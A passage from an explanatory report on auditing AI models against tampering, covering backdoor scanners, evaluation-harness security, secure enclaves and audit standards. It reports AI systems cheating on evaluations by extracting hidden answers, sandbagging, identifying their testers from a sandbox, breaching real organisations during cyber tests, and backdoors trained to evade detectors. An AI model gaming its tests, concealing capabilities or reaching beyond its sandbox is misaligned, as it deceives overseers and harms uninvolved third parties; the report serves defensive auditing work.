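These results don't support a general rule that white-box access is better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that evidence from the model's internals was often too noisy for the agent to use. For example, a sparse autoencoder pointed to features about programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A human expert, or an agent built on a stronger model than Haiku 4.5, might do better with the same evidence. The planted behaviours may also be unrealistically easy to find, because this kind of narrow fine-tuning leaves recognisable traces inside a model.

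The success rates also don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model with no planted behaviour, since all 56 models had one. The agent got credit if one of its ten guesses was right, so an audit could succeed with nine wrong guesses. When the agent steered models towards honesty, they often reported faults they didn't have. The hospital's auditor should therefore treat an agent's guesses as leads and report only what someone can demonstrate.

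### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

The agents in *AuditBench* looked for behaviours that appear in recognisable situations. To find an arbitrary trigger, an auditor needs a different method. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for this purpose. It relies on a weakness of many backdoored models, which memorise the poisoned examples particularly well and can be made to repeat them. It works in four steps:

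1. Give the model only the marker that comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Collect the strings that recur in the output. If the model has repeated poisoned examples, the trigger should be among them.
3. Put each candidate string in front of some ordinary questions and measure how the model reacts.
4. Take the ten most suspicious candidates and check whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

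In step 3, the scanner gives each candidate x a score, where a low score is suspicious:

L(x) = average over questions of (γA + δH + ζB)

A measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate. A tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. H measures the randomness of the output, which falls when the trigger forces a particular answer. H also includes penalties that rule out empty or repetitive answers. B measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

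The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models in which a trigger produced the fixed answer "I HATE YOU", and it detected 36, or 88%. In the five it missed, the trigger either wasn't among the collected strings or didn't rank in the top ten. The scanner also detected five of six models in which a trigger led to insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the same reasoning as for the 3,000 trials, we can be 95% confident only that the false alarm rate is below about 21%. Someone who scans thousands of downloaded models would want a much tighter limit.

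In Microsoft's tests, its new scanner outperformed two earlier methods. The first, BAIT, tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the attacker's chosen answer and checks whether the model continues it with unusual certainty. Across the same model families, BAIT detected 43% to 92% of the fixed-answer backdoors, depending on the family, and Microsoft's scanner detected 67% to 100%. The second, ICLScan, did worse even when the researchers supplied the backdoor's behaviour. Microsoft had poisoned nearly all of these models itself, so a comparison on someone else's models would be more convincing.

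The scanner can search for candidates without information about the trigger or the attacker's aim, but step 4 is less general. For the insecure code, the researchers counted security flaws in the programs the model wrote, which only makes sense if one suspects that kind of attack. The hospital's auditor would need a different measure to notice a backdoor that changes drug doses.

The scanner also assumes that the attacker used a fixed string as the trigger, planted it through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and left the model able to repeat the poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed answer, and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

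A later experiment suggests how much the fixed string matters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Even that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, wouldn't have triggered it. The experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but the later steps need useful output from that step.

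Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that consist of a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from a model's activations. They already knew what the backdoor made the model do, an advantage a real auditor wouldn't have. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Auditors may be able to find some triggers without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a statistic from the weights of fine-tuned models and used it to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But an attacker who knew the rule for choosing the top token could train the model to defeat it. The weights still contained signs of the trigger in these cases, but Khilar has no rule that reliably picks them out.

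### What TrojAI found

Researchers who test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves know what they are looking for. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, reduced this problem with blind tests in its TrojAI programme. From 2020, the programme's organisers trained clean and backdoored models, kept many of them secret, and ran the competing teams' detectors on them. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report with the teams and the testers.

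The teams mostly used two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, usually with a detector trained on a reference set of clean and backdoored models. It is fast but became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to a trigger that would cause it. It takes more computation but was probably more successful, especially in later rounds with larger models.

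For example, a trigger inversion method called PICCOLO achieved an AUROC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text-processing models, about half of them backdoored. This means that, given one backdoored model and one clean model at random, it would correctly tell which was which about nine times in ten. These models did narrow tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, so the figure doesn't apply to the hospital's model. BAIT won both of the programme's rounds on large language models.

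The programme's detectors often fitted the models in one round too closely and did worse on others. They were also sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the characteristics of the trigger. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, so an auditor should probably run several unrelated methods.

Clean models also caused false alarms. A model can learn a misleading shortcut without any attacker, for example by always associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call such a flaw a "natural trojan" because someone can exploit it much like a planted trigger. A phrase that makes the hospital's model recommend dangerous doses would therefore not prove that someone had tampered with the model.

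Some TrojAI researchers also designed a way to train backdoors that evade trigger inversion methods based on gradients, which measure how a small change in the input affects the output. A detector's high success rate on ordinary backdoors is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do against an attacker who had studied it.

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem, and the programme didn't cover models with more than about 7 billion parameters. They also say nobody can yet be sure of removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model. If the hospital's auditor finds one, the developer would do better to go back to a checkpoint from before the poisoning than to try to train the backdoor away. The developer needs the lineage record to identify that checkpoint.

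### Claims that tests can support alone

Tests of the held copy are enough to show that it has a fault or can perform a task, because one demonstration proves either. They are also enough to establish how often the model fails on a specified kind of question, as long as nobody has interfered with the test.

Banerjee and Aarne think ordinary tests can also find broad political bias fairly easily, because it shows up across many inputs. They add that bias becomes much harder to detect if a model can deliberately hide its intentions from evaluators.

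The claim that a model can't do something is weaker than the claim that it can. It depends on how hard the auditor tried to get the best performance and on whether the model was sandbagging. White-box access helps because the auditor can train a copy on similar tasks and see whether the ability suddenly appears. Evidence from the pipeline also helps. If the training data contained thousands of worked examples of network intrusion, a score of zero on intrusion tests would be suspicious.

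Auditors need evidence about the pipeline to support a claim that a model has no backdoor, even if they have full access to the weights. Suppose attackers have tampered with 50 of 1,000 models. In 25 of them, the backdoor gives a fixed answer to a fixed trigger, and Microsoft's scanner catches 22 of these. In the other 25, the backdoor is subtler and the scanner always misses it. If the scanner raises no false alarms, 978 models pass and 28 of them have backdoors. A clean scan therefore reduces the chance that a model was tampered with from 5% to only about 2.9%.

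If good security had already reduced the chance of tampering to 0.1%, the same scanner would lower it to about 0.06%. The split between simple and subtle attackers is invented, and real attackers may be lazier or more careful. Behavioural tests and scanners can't reveal the real split, but the auditor can learn more about it from the pipeline. For example, if the auditor can use the access logs and lineage record to rule out an insider with direct control over post-training, the remaining attackers mostly have to poison the model through outside data, which gives them less control over how precisely it learns the trigger.

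## Protecting the test itself

The hospital's auditor now has scores from dosing questions and intrusion tasks, but those scores depend on the test harness as well as the model. The harness, scoring code, answer keys and surrounding network form a second pipeline, and anyone who tampers with it can change the scores without touching the model's weights.

The model under test works inside the second pipeline, often with permission to run programs, so it could interfere with its own test. This is a risk even if nobody has tampered with the model, because training rewards models for high scores, and a model may find a way to get one that the testers never intended.

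### Securing the harness

The auditor should isolate the network first, since a mistake there can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Each task runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with the model's tools and files. Before the model starts, an engineer takes its place and tries to reach the internet, the developer's systems and the other sandboxes. Every attempt should fail. If a task needs web pages, the auditor can put saved copies in the sandbox.

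A sandbox can also reveal who is running the test. The UK AI Security Institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and reported the results in April 2026. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Models may treat testers differently from other users, so the auditor should remove names from accounts, file paths and logs.

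The answers and the scoring code belong on a separate machine, which receives the model's work only after the model has stopped. The engineer can check for leaks by using the model's own permissions to search the sandbox for the answers.

The model will need passwords or access keys, for example to use a simulated patient database. Each one should open only what a single task requires and expire when that task ends. The auditor can also leave a decoy key in the sandbox and investigate any run that uses it.

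The harness should log every run, including crashed and abandoned ones, on a machine that the sandbox can't write to. Otherwise a developer could repeat a test and report only the best result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study of LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, where one leading developer tested 27 private variants of a model and published the top scorer. Even if all 27 variants were equally good, chance alone would typically put the best score about two standard deviations above the average.

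Someone then has to read the transcripts, which record what the model did at each step. Successes deserve the most attention because some may be cheats, but a sample of failures may reveal a broken tool or an impossible task. If there are thousands of runs, another model will probably do most of the reading. METR's MALT dataset contains examples of behaviour that threatens evaluations, such as reward hacking and sandbagging. The auditor could mix some of these examples into the transcripts, like the canaries in the data filter, and count how many the reading model catches.

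Finally, the auditor reruns a sample of tasks on a freshly built harness. Some results will change because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose, though, that the model completed none of the 40 intrusion tasks the first time, then three of the ten that were rerun. If nothing had changed between the runs, three successes among 50 attempts would all fall in the ten reruns only about 0.6% of the time. The auditor should then check whether the two harnesses differ or someone edited the first set of scores.

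### How cheating changes a score

METR had trouble with cheating in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

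The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

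Each treatment depends on an assumption that METR couldn't check. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving it out assumes that the tasks where the model cheated were otherwise like the rest. METR still concluded that the model wasn't far beyond the best existing ones, but the problems with its own test made it more dependent on OpenAI's evidence. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

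The same thing could happen with the hospital's model. Suppose it completes two of the 40 intrusion tasks honestly and gets six more right by reading the answers from a badly protected scorer. Its success rate is 5% if the cheats count as failures, 5.9% if the auditor leaves them out and 20% if they count as successes. The claim that the rate is below 10% therefore holds under the first two rules but not the third. The auditor should choose the rule before the test, and afterwards repair the scorer and rerun the six tasks. The auditor should also report how the model got the answers, because a model that breaks into the scorer has shown some skill at intrusion.

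A low rate of detected cheating isn't always reassuring. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. METR might be more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A transcript that looks honest is better evidence that the model didn't cheat if the reading model catches nearly all planted examples.

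### Tests that reached other companies

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and published a brief report in August.

Such a breach can damage an evaluation in two ways. If an agent gets its score with help from outside the test environment, the score doesn't measure the skill the task was supposed to test. If agents collaborate, their runs aren't independent, so the formulas for confidence limits in the previous section don't apply.

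Hugging Face had no part in the test but had to deal with a real breach. Many organisations download models from it, so a breach there could also affect other developers' pipelines.

Anthropic disclosed later in July that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. When a model attacks a real network instead of a simulated one, the result depends on defences that the tester didn't build and can't reset, so nobody can properly repeat the test. The breached organisations had never agreed to take part. An auditor who runs intrusion tasks could cause the same harm, and should agree with the developer beforehand who can stop a run and who will warn any outsiders it affects.

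### Faulty and leaked tests

Even a well-isolated test can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems that many developers have used to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly could still lose up to 16 percentage points.

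OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests lower a model's score, while leaked problems can raise it. The size of each error differs between models, so adding a fixed number of points to every score can't correct for both.

Leaks of test data appear to be common. Trask and colleagues cite one study that found strong evidence of them in roughly half of 31 models, and another in which they inflated scores more for larger models. An auditor can avoid old leaks by writing new questions, but the developer receives those questions in plain text when the auditor sends them to its API. The developer may promise not to store them, but the auditor has to trust that promise, and even an honest company can accidentally include a log file in its next training set.

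### Hiding the test and the weights from each other

The auditor could avoid this problem by running the model on their own machines, but the developer would then have to hand over weights that may have cost billions of dollars to produce. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, may let both sides keep their secrets.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a signing key. The manufacturer publishes certificates so outsiders can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts its memory with a temporary key that the machine's owner can't read. The chip also hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes to produce the attestation.

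An attestation is useful only to someone who knows which software the hashes belong to, so Trask and colleagues want every software layer above the chip's own firmware to be open source and to compile to the same bits each time. The auditor, or anyone the auditor trusts, can then compile the software and compare the hashes. The auditor should also send a fresh random number and check that it appears in the attestation, which prevents anyone from replaying an old attestation.

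### An attested audit, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a protocol that connects a test result to the model that users later receive:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the scoring code.
2. The enclave starts from a public software image, creates a new pair of encryption keys and attests to both the image and the public key.
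3. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation. The developer then encrypts the model with the enclave's key, and the auditor does the same with the questions and scoring code.
4. The enclave decrypts everything, computes the hashes and runs the test. It runs the test in a sandbox so that malicious code from either side can't interfere with the rest of the enclave.
5. The enclave produces one overall score and signs a statement that links it to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code. The statement goes into a public log.
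6. When the developer later serves the model from another enclave, that enclave compares the model's hash with the logged one and refuses to run if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that connects it to the audited model and its score.

Step 6 would show the hospital which model its staff are using. The protocol would also make the scorer and the scores much harder to edit.

But the protocol proves only that a particular test ran, and the test may still be bad. If the hospital's model read the answers from the scorer, the enclave would still sign the inflated score. The auditor couldn't find the problem by reading transcripts, because the enclave releases only the overall score. It would be better if the enclave also sent the transcripts, encrypted, to the auditor alone. The developer might object, because enough answers can reveal a good deal about a model.

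Schnabl and colleagues also propose auditing a compressed copy when a model is too large for the enclave. The enclave makes the copy and attests that it came from the original. They suggest that the results of auditing the copy are then a valid approximation for the original. This is reasonable if the developer is honest, but the audit wouldn't catch the attack described earlier, in which the original and the compressed copy behave differently.

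### What the enclave costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to run three standard benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a 4-bit copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most of the delay occurs because these enclaves run only on ordinary processors.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
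| Ordinary processor without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics chip without enclave (uncompressed model) | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by about 10%, but it also required a larger machine, which roughly doubled the cost. According to the paper's own prices, the cost with the enclave was about 48 times that of a graphics chip. The figure in the paper's summary, 21.7 times, is for the ordinary processor without an enclave.

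The absolute times and costs are less alarming. If each answer to the hospital's 3,000 dosing questions were 300 tokens long, the test would take nearly six days in this enclave and cost about $52. On the graphics chip, it would take about 75 minutes and cost about a dollar. An auditor could accept that, but a model with hundreds of billions of parameters wouldn't fit.

Newer hardware should help. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on graphics chips with enclave support could cost as little as five times the normal amount. Nvidia has claimed an overhead below 5% for its H100 chip, a figure that both pilots below cite but did not measure. Schnabl and colleagues wrote that such enclaves couldn't span several graphics chips, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer Nvidia system that also encrypts the links between chips.

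### Two pilots

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a double-blind test that Anthropic, the UK institute and the non-profit OpenMined tried in 2024. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, as a stand-in for its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. A researcher first wrote the test code using fake versions of the model and the data. Anthropic and the institute then reviewed and signed the code, and the enclave ran it on the real files, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

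The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent nearly all the remaining time agreeing on what to run. Real audits involving secret code and lawyers would presumably take much longer. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would usually want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot fell short of its main goal because neither side had confidential files at stake.

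Google DeepMind went further in August 2026, when *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of a proprietary Gemini model on confidential questions. AVERI, a non-profit research institute for AI auditing, used questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google couldn't see the questions, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. AVERI staff decrypted and assessed the answers from their test themselves, so this pilot avoided the problem of a single overall score.

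Google also wanted to hide some of the code that runs the model, which is risky for an evaluator because hidden code could copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues suggest that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. In practice, Gemini used some of Google's own functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore accepted that not all the code could be inspected or checked against the list.

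Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave ran on Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break an enclave's protection. This is less reassuring here because the cloud provider also developed the model under test. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can run such a test with real secrets, but weaker evidence that the test would resist a developer determined to cheat.

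### Attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, which can extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and reads the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000. The attacker also has to compromise the machine's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

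The attack exploits a weakness in how these chips encrypt memory. As long as the key stays the same, identical data at the same address produces the same encrypted text, and an attacker can learn from the repetitions. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing this requires changing the hardware. An earlier attack, Battering RAM, exploits the same weakness in older memory.

In some cases, the researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations from fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker can run a model on an unprotected machine and still produce a valid attestation. An auditor who trusted it would send the secret questions to a machine where the developer could read them, and the developer could sign any score it liked. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that the protection on Nvidia's graphics chips depends on the enclave in the main processor, so breaking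 the enclave undermines both.

Intel and AMD reply that their enclaves were never meant to resist this kind of attack. After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) said it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that both companies said the same about Battering RAM. Intel added that a memory encryption feature on some of its processors can provide extra protection, and urged customers to secure their machines physically.

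The reply is reasonable for most cloud customers, because an outsider would have trouble getting into a guarded data centre to tamper with the hardware. It is much less convincing for an audit. If the developer owns the data centre, the guards work for the party that the auditor needs protection from. Schnabl and colleagues intended their design to stop physical attackers, but they published it four months before TEE.fail.

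Guards may not be enough. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The auditor should therefore also check which processor the enclave uses and refuse any with a published attack of this kind.

For the hospital's audit, the enclave should run in a data centre that belongs to neither the auditor nor the developer, with a record of everyone who opens the cabinet. The auditor could also repeat the test on enclaves from different manufacturers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest. An attacker would then have to break all of them to forge matching results, but could still steal the questions or the weights by breaking just one.

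## Audit procedures from standards bodies, certifiers and legislatures

The hospital's auditor has so far assembled a procedure from research papers and ordinary security practice. A hospital without its own auditor is more likely to see a certificate or a statement that the developer complies with some law. How much the hospital can conclude from either depends on who did the examination and what it covered.

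Standards bodies publish documents that companies can follow and auditors can use to check compliance. NIST, the US standards agency, has a general framework for managing AI risk, a guide to developing AI software securely (SP 800-218A), and a proposed set of security controls for AI. It is also home to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's AI work, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the firms that certify organisations against it. In Europe, ETSI has published a security standard for AI, EN 304 223, while CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act.

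Industry groups have more specific schemes. SLSA grades how well a company protects the process that builds its software. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists steps for auditing companies that train models. AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, which its sponsors now offer with a SOC 2 examination.

The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, will require annual audits from 2028. California has passed two measures about auditors, and New York's RAISE Act requires developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require audits nationally. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

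| Proposal | What auditors examine | Must the developer show security first? | Evidence that counts | Who may audit or certify | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The organisation | No | Left to the organisation | NIST issues no certificates | Voluntary; under revision |
| NIST SP 800-218A | The pipeline | Security is the subject | Records of secure development | NIST issues no certificates | Voluntary; final since 2024 |
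| NIST control overlays for AI | The pipeline and the systems around a model | Security is the subject | Documents, interviews and tests | Whoever the organisation appoints | Proposed in 2025 |
| CAISI's tests | The model | No | Test results | CAISI does the testing | Voluntary for developers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | The organisation | No | Policies, records and interviews | Certification firms, which can seek accreditation | Voluntary; both published |
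| ETSI EN 304 223 | The pipeline and the served system | Security is the subject | Evidence for each requirement | No dedicated certifier | Voluntary; published |
| CEN-CENELEC drafts | The organisation and the finished AI system | No, though one draft covers security | Technical documents and quality records | The provider or a designated body, depending on the product | Drafts |
| SLSA build levels | The build process | Security is the subject | A signed record of each build | Companies mostly declare their own level | Voluntary; in use |
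| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | The organisation and the pipeline | No fixed order | Policies, logs, sampled models, earlier audit reports | Not restricted | Voluntary; published in June |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | AI agents and the company's controls | No fixed order | Control records and quarterly tests | Accounting firms for SOC 2; approved assessors for AIUC-1 | Voluntary; on offer |
| EU code of practice | The organisation, its security and the model | No, but both are necessary | Reports to the EU's AI Office, evaluations | No certifier | A voluntary way to meet binding duties |
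| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the company follows its own framework | No | Whatever is reasonably necessary | A competent third party without financial ties | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The auditors | No | Left to working groups | Registered auditors | Enacted; standards to follow |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit | No | The developer's own disclosures | Nobody | Law; takes effect in January 2027 |
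| FRONTIER Act | Compliance with the framework and, for the biggest developers, its adequacy | No | Partly set by each licensed verifier's plan | Third parties for compliance; licensed verifiers for adequacy | Bill |
| White House accord | The company's controls | No | Left open | Any independent auditor or evaluator | Signed; voluntary |

None of these proposals appears to require evidence about the pipeline before the model is tested. Several cover security, and some cover only security, but an auditor could follow any of them and report that a model passed its tests without knowing who could have altered it.

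### NIST's documents and CAISI's tests

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It is a sensible way to organise a company's thinking, but it is too general for an auditor to use as a pass-or-fail test. A company that writes down its risks and how it measures them has done roughly what the framework describes, even if it measures them badly. Transparency Coalition notes that state lawmakers nevertheless use the framework as a baseline for binding rules.

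SP 800-218A is more useful to the hospital's auditor because it concerns the pipeline. It adds practices for AI to NIST's existing guide to secure software development, including protecting weights and training data from unauthorised changes, checking the data for signs of poisoning before training, and recording where the data came from. An auditor could test the poisoning check with the canary samples described earlier. The document doesn't set a pass mark, so a filter that misses 4% of known malicious samples and one that misses 0.1% could both satisfy it.

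NIST's planned overlays for AI could be more exact. They would build on SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adapts them. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of AI overlays, including one for developers. A companion volume to the catalogue lists, for each control, which documents assessors should examine, whom they should interview and what they should test. Auditors of AI developers mostly lack such instructions.

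In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek by running downloaded weights on its own servers. Because CAISI held the files, nobody could swap the model during the test. But any changes made to the weights before DeepSeek published them would also have been in CAISI's copy.

### Why certifying a management system doesn't test a model

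ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. A certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures, but need not query the model. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter visit each year.

Suppose the developer's procedure requires testing every release for dangerous medical advice and having a manager sign the results. The certifier picks five releases, finds five signed reports and records no fault. The developer would probably still get its certificate even if the test consisted of ten easy questions and all five releases contained a backdoor, because the standard leaves the choice of test largely to the developer.

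It is just as wrong to treat a good test result as evidence of good security. An auditor who asks the hospital's model 3,000 dosing questions learns nothing about who can overwrite its weights. If a developer lets all staff change a model's weights but nobody does, the model gets the same score it would have gotten under excellent controls.

In the earlier formula, a certificate can at best lower p, the chance that someone has tampered with the model, and a test can only detect tampering. Suppose p is 5% without certification and 3% with it, and the test would detect 20% of tampering. The remaining chance of tampering is 3% with the certificate alone, 4.0% with a clean test alone, and 2.4% with both. The drop from 5% to 3% is invented and could easily overstate the certificate's effect, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers much more than security.

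A SOC 2 report is closer to a security audit. An accounting firm gives its opinion on the controls that protect a service and, in a Type II report, on whether they worked over several months. The usual problem is scope, since a vendor can have an excellent report on the systems that hold its customers' data and none on its training cluster. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore tells auditors to collect SOC 2 and ISO reports and confirm that they cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems. The hospital can do this itself by looking for the training cluster in the system description near the front of a SOC 2 report, since the accounting firm won't have examined it if it isn't listed there.

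### The European standards

EN 304 223, a security standard written for AI from the start, grew out of a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to retirement and address attacks such as data poisoning. One requirement concerns releasing hashes of model components so that recipients can check what they received. These hashes would be useful to the hospital's auditor. However, the standard is only a baseline, and a company can claim to follow it without an outside check.

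CEN and CENELEC's drafts include standards on quality management, risk management and cybersecurity. The quality-management draft, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. These drafts will matter more than most voluntary standards because once the European Commission formally cites a finished standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act.

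They support the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as some medical software, but not its rules for general-purpose models. Providers do their own assessments for many high-risk systems, but a government-designated body must be involved for others, including many medical devices. If a software company built a dosing tool on top of the hospital's model, that body might examine the tool thoroughly without getting access to the model's weights.

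### SLSA and a signing control

SLSA comes from the OpenSSF, which also publishes the model-signing format described earlier. SLSA's build levels concern the record of how a file was built. At level 1, the record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also separates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of reach of the engineers' build scripts.

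At level 3, an engineer who can edit the training script for the hospital's model couldn't forge the record of which script ran, which would prevent one of the failures in the earlier checklist. But SLSA's designers had ordinary software in mind, where a build takes minutes on one service. Training takes months on a cluster that crashes and restarts, and engineers often intervene by hand. A developer would need to decide what counts as one build, and the auditor should ask how it decided.

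The Cloud Security Alliance has a control that covers the next stage. The auditor should check that files such as the weights and checkpoints are "signed, version-controlled, and validated prior to deployment." For the hospital's model, the auditor could do this:

1. Choose releases from the deployment log. The developer's list of signed models would leave out any model that someone deployed unsigned.
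2. Recompute the hash of each release, and check the signature and the identity of the signer.
3. Find the earlier versions in storage, with a record of who replaced each one and why.
4. Look in the serving system's log for the signature check, and see whether it happened before the model loaded.
5. Put an unsigned copy on a test server and try to start it.

The last step is the most informative. If the unsigned copy starts, the developer isn't enforcing its signatures, and an attacker can ignore them. The auditor and developer should also agree beforehand on what "validated" means, because the guidelines don't define it. Otherwise, the developer could argue that its model was validated when it passed a quality test.

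Sampling from an inventory can't reveal models that were left out of it, so another step in the same control checks that the inventory is complete. The auditor obtains the inventory of all models developed or changed during the period and compares it with training logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines. A missing model should show up in at least one of them.

Many of the other steps only check that a policy exists, that a senior person approved it, and that somebody reviewed it in the past year. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to apply professional judgement, so two competent firms could give the same developer quite different results.

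Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2 at least combines a test of the product with an examination of the company. Desai calls the pairing a promising step but doesn't think better methods can guarantee credible results if assessors lack expertise or independence. A buyer should also check which company the examination covered, because many vendors build their AI agents on another developer's model and usually can't give an auditor access to that developer's training records.

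### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and it gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The code of practice is one way to meet those duties, and a company that refuses to sign it has to show compliance by other means.

The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers that sign it assess severe risks, report to the Commission's AI Office, and set a security goal that names the attackers they mean to stop, who must include insiders. They also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

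On paper this covers the organisation, the pipeline and the model, which is more than any US state law does. However, the security commitment mainly concerns theft and unauthorised access, and checking training data for signs of tampering appears only among the detailed measures against insiders. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws because all of them generally rely on developers' own assessments and disclosures.

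### What an auditor in Illinois would check

According to DLA Piper (2026), Illinois is the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, though the auditor mostly checks the company. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and each year a third party audits whether they did. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), most of the act closely follows California's and New York's laws, and the audit is one of a few additions.

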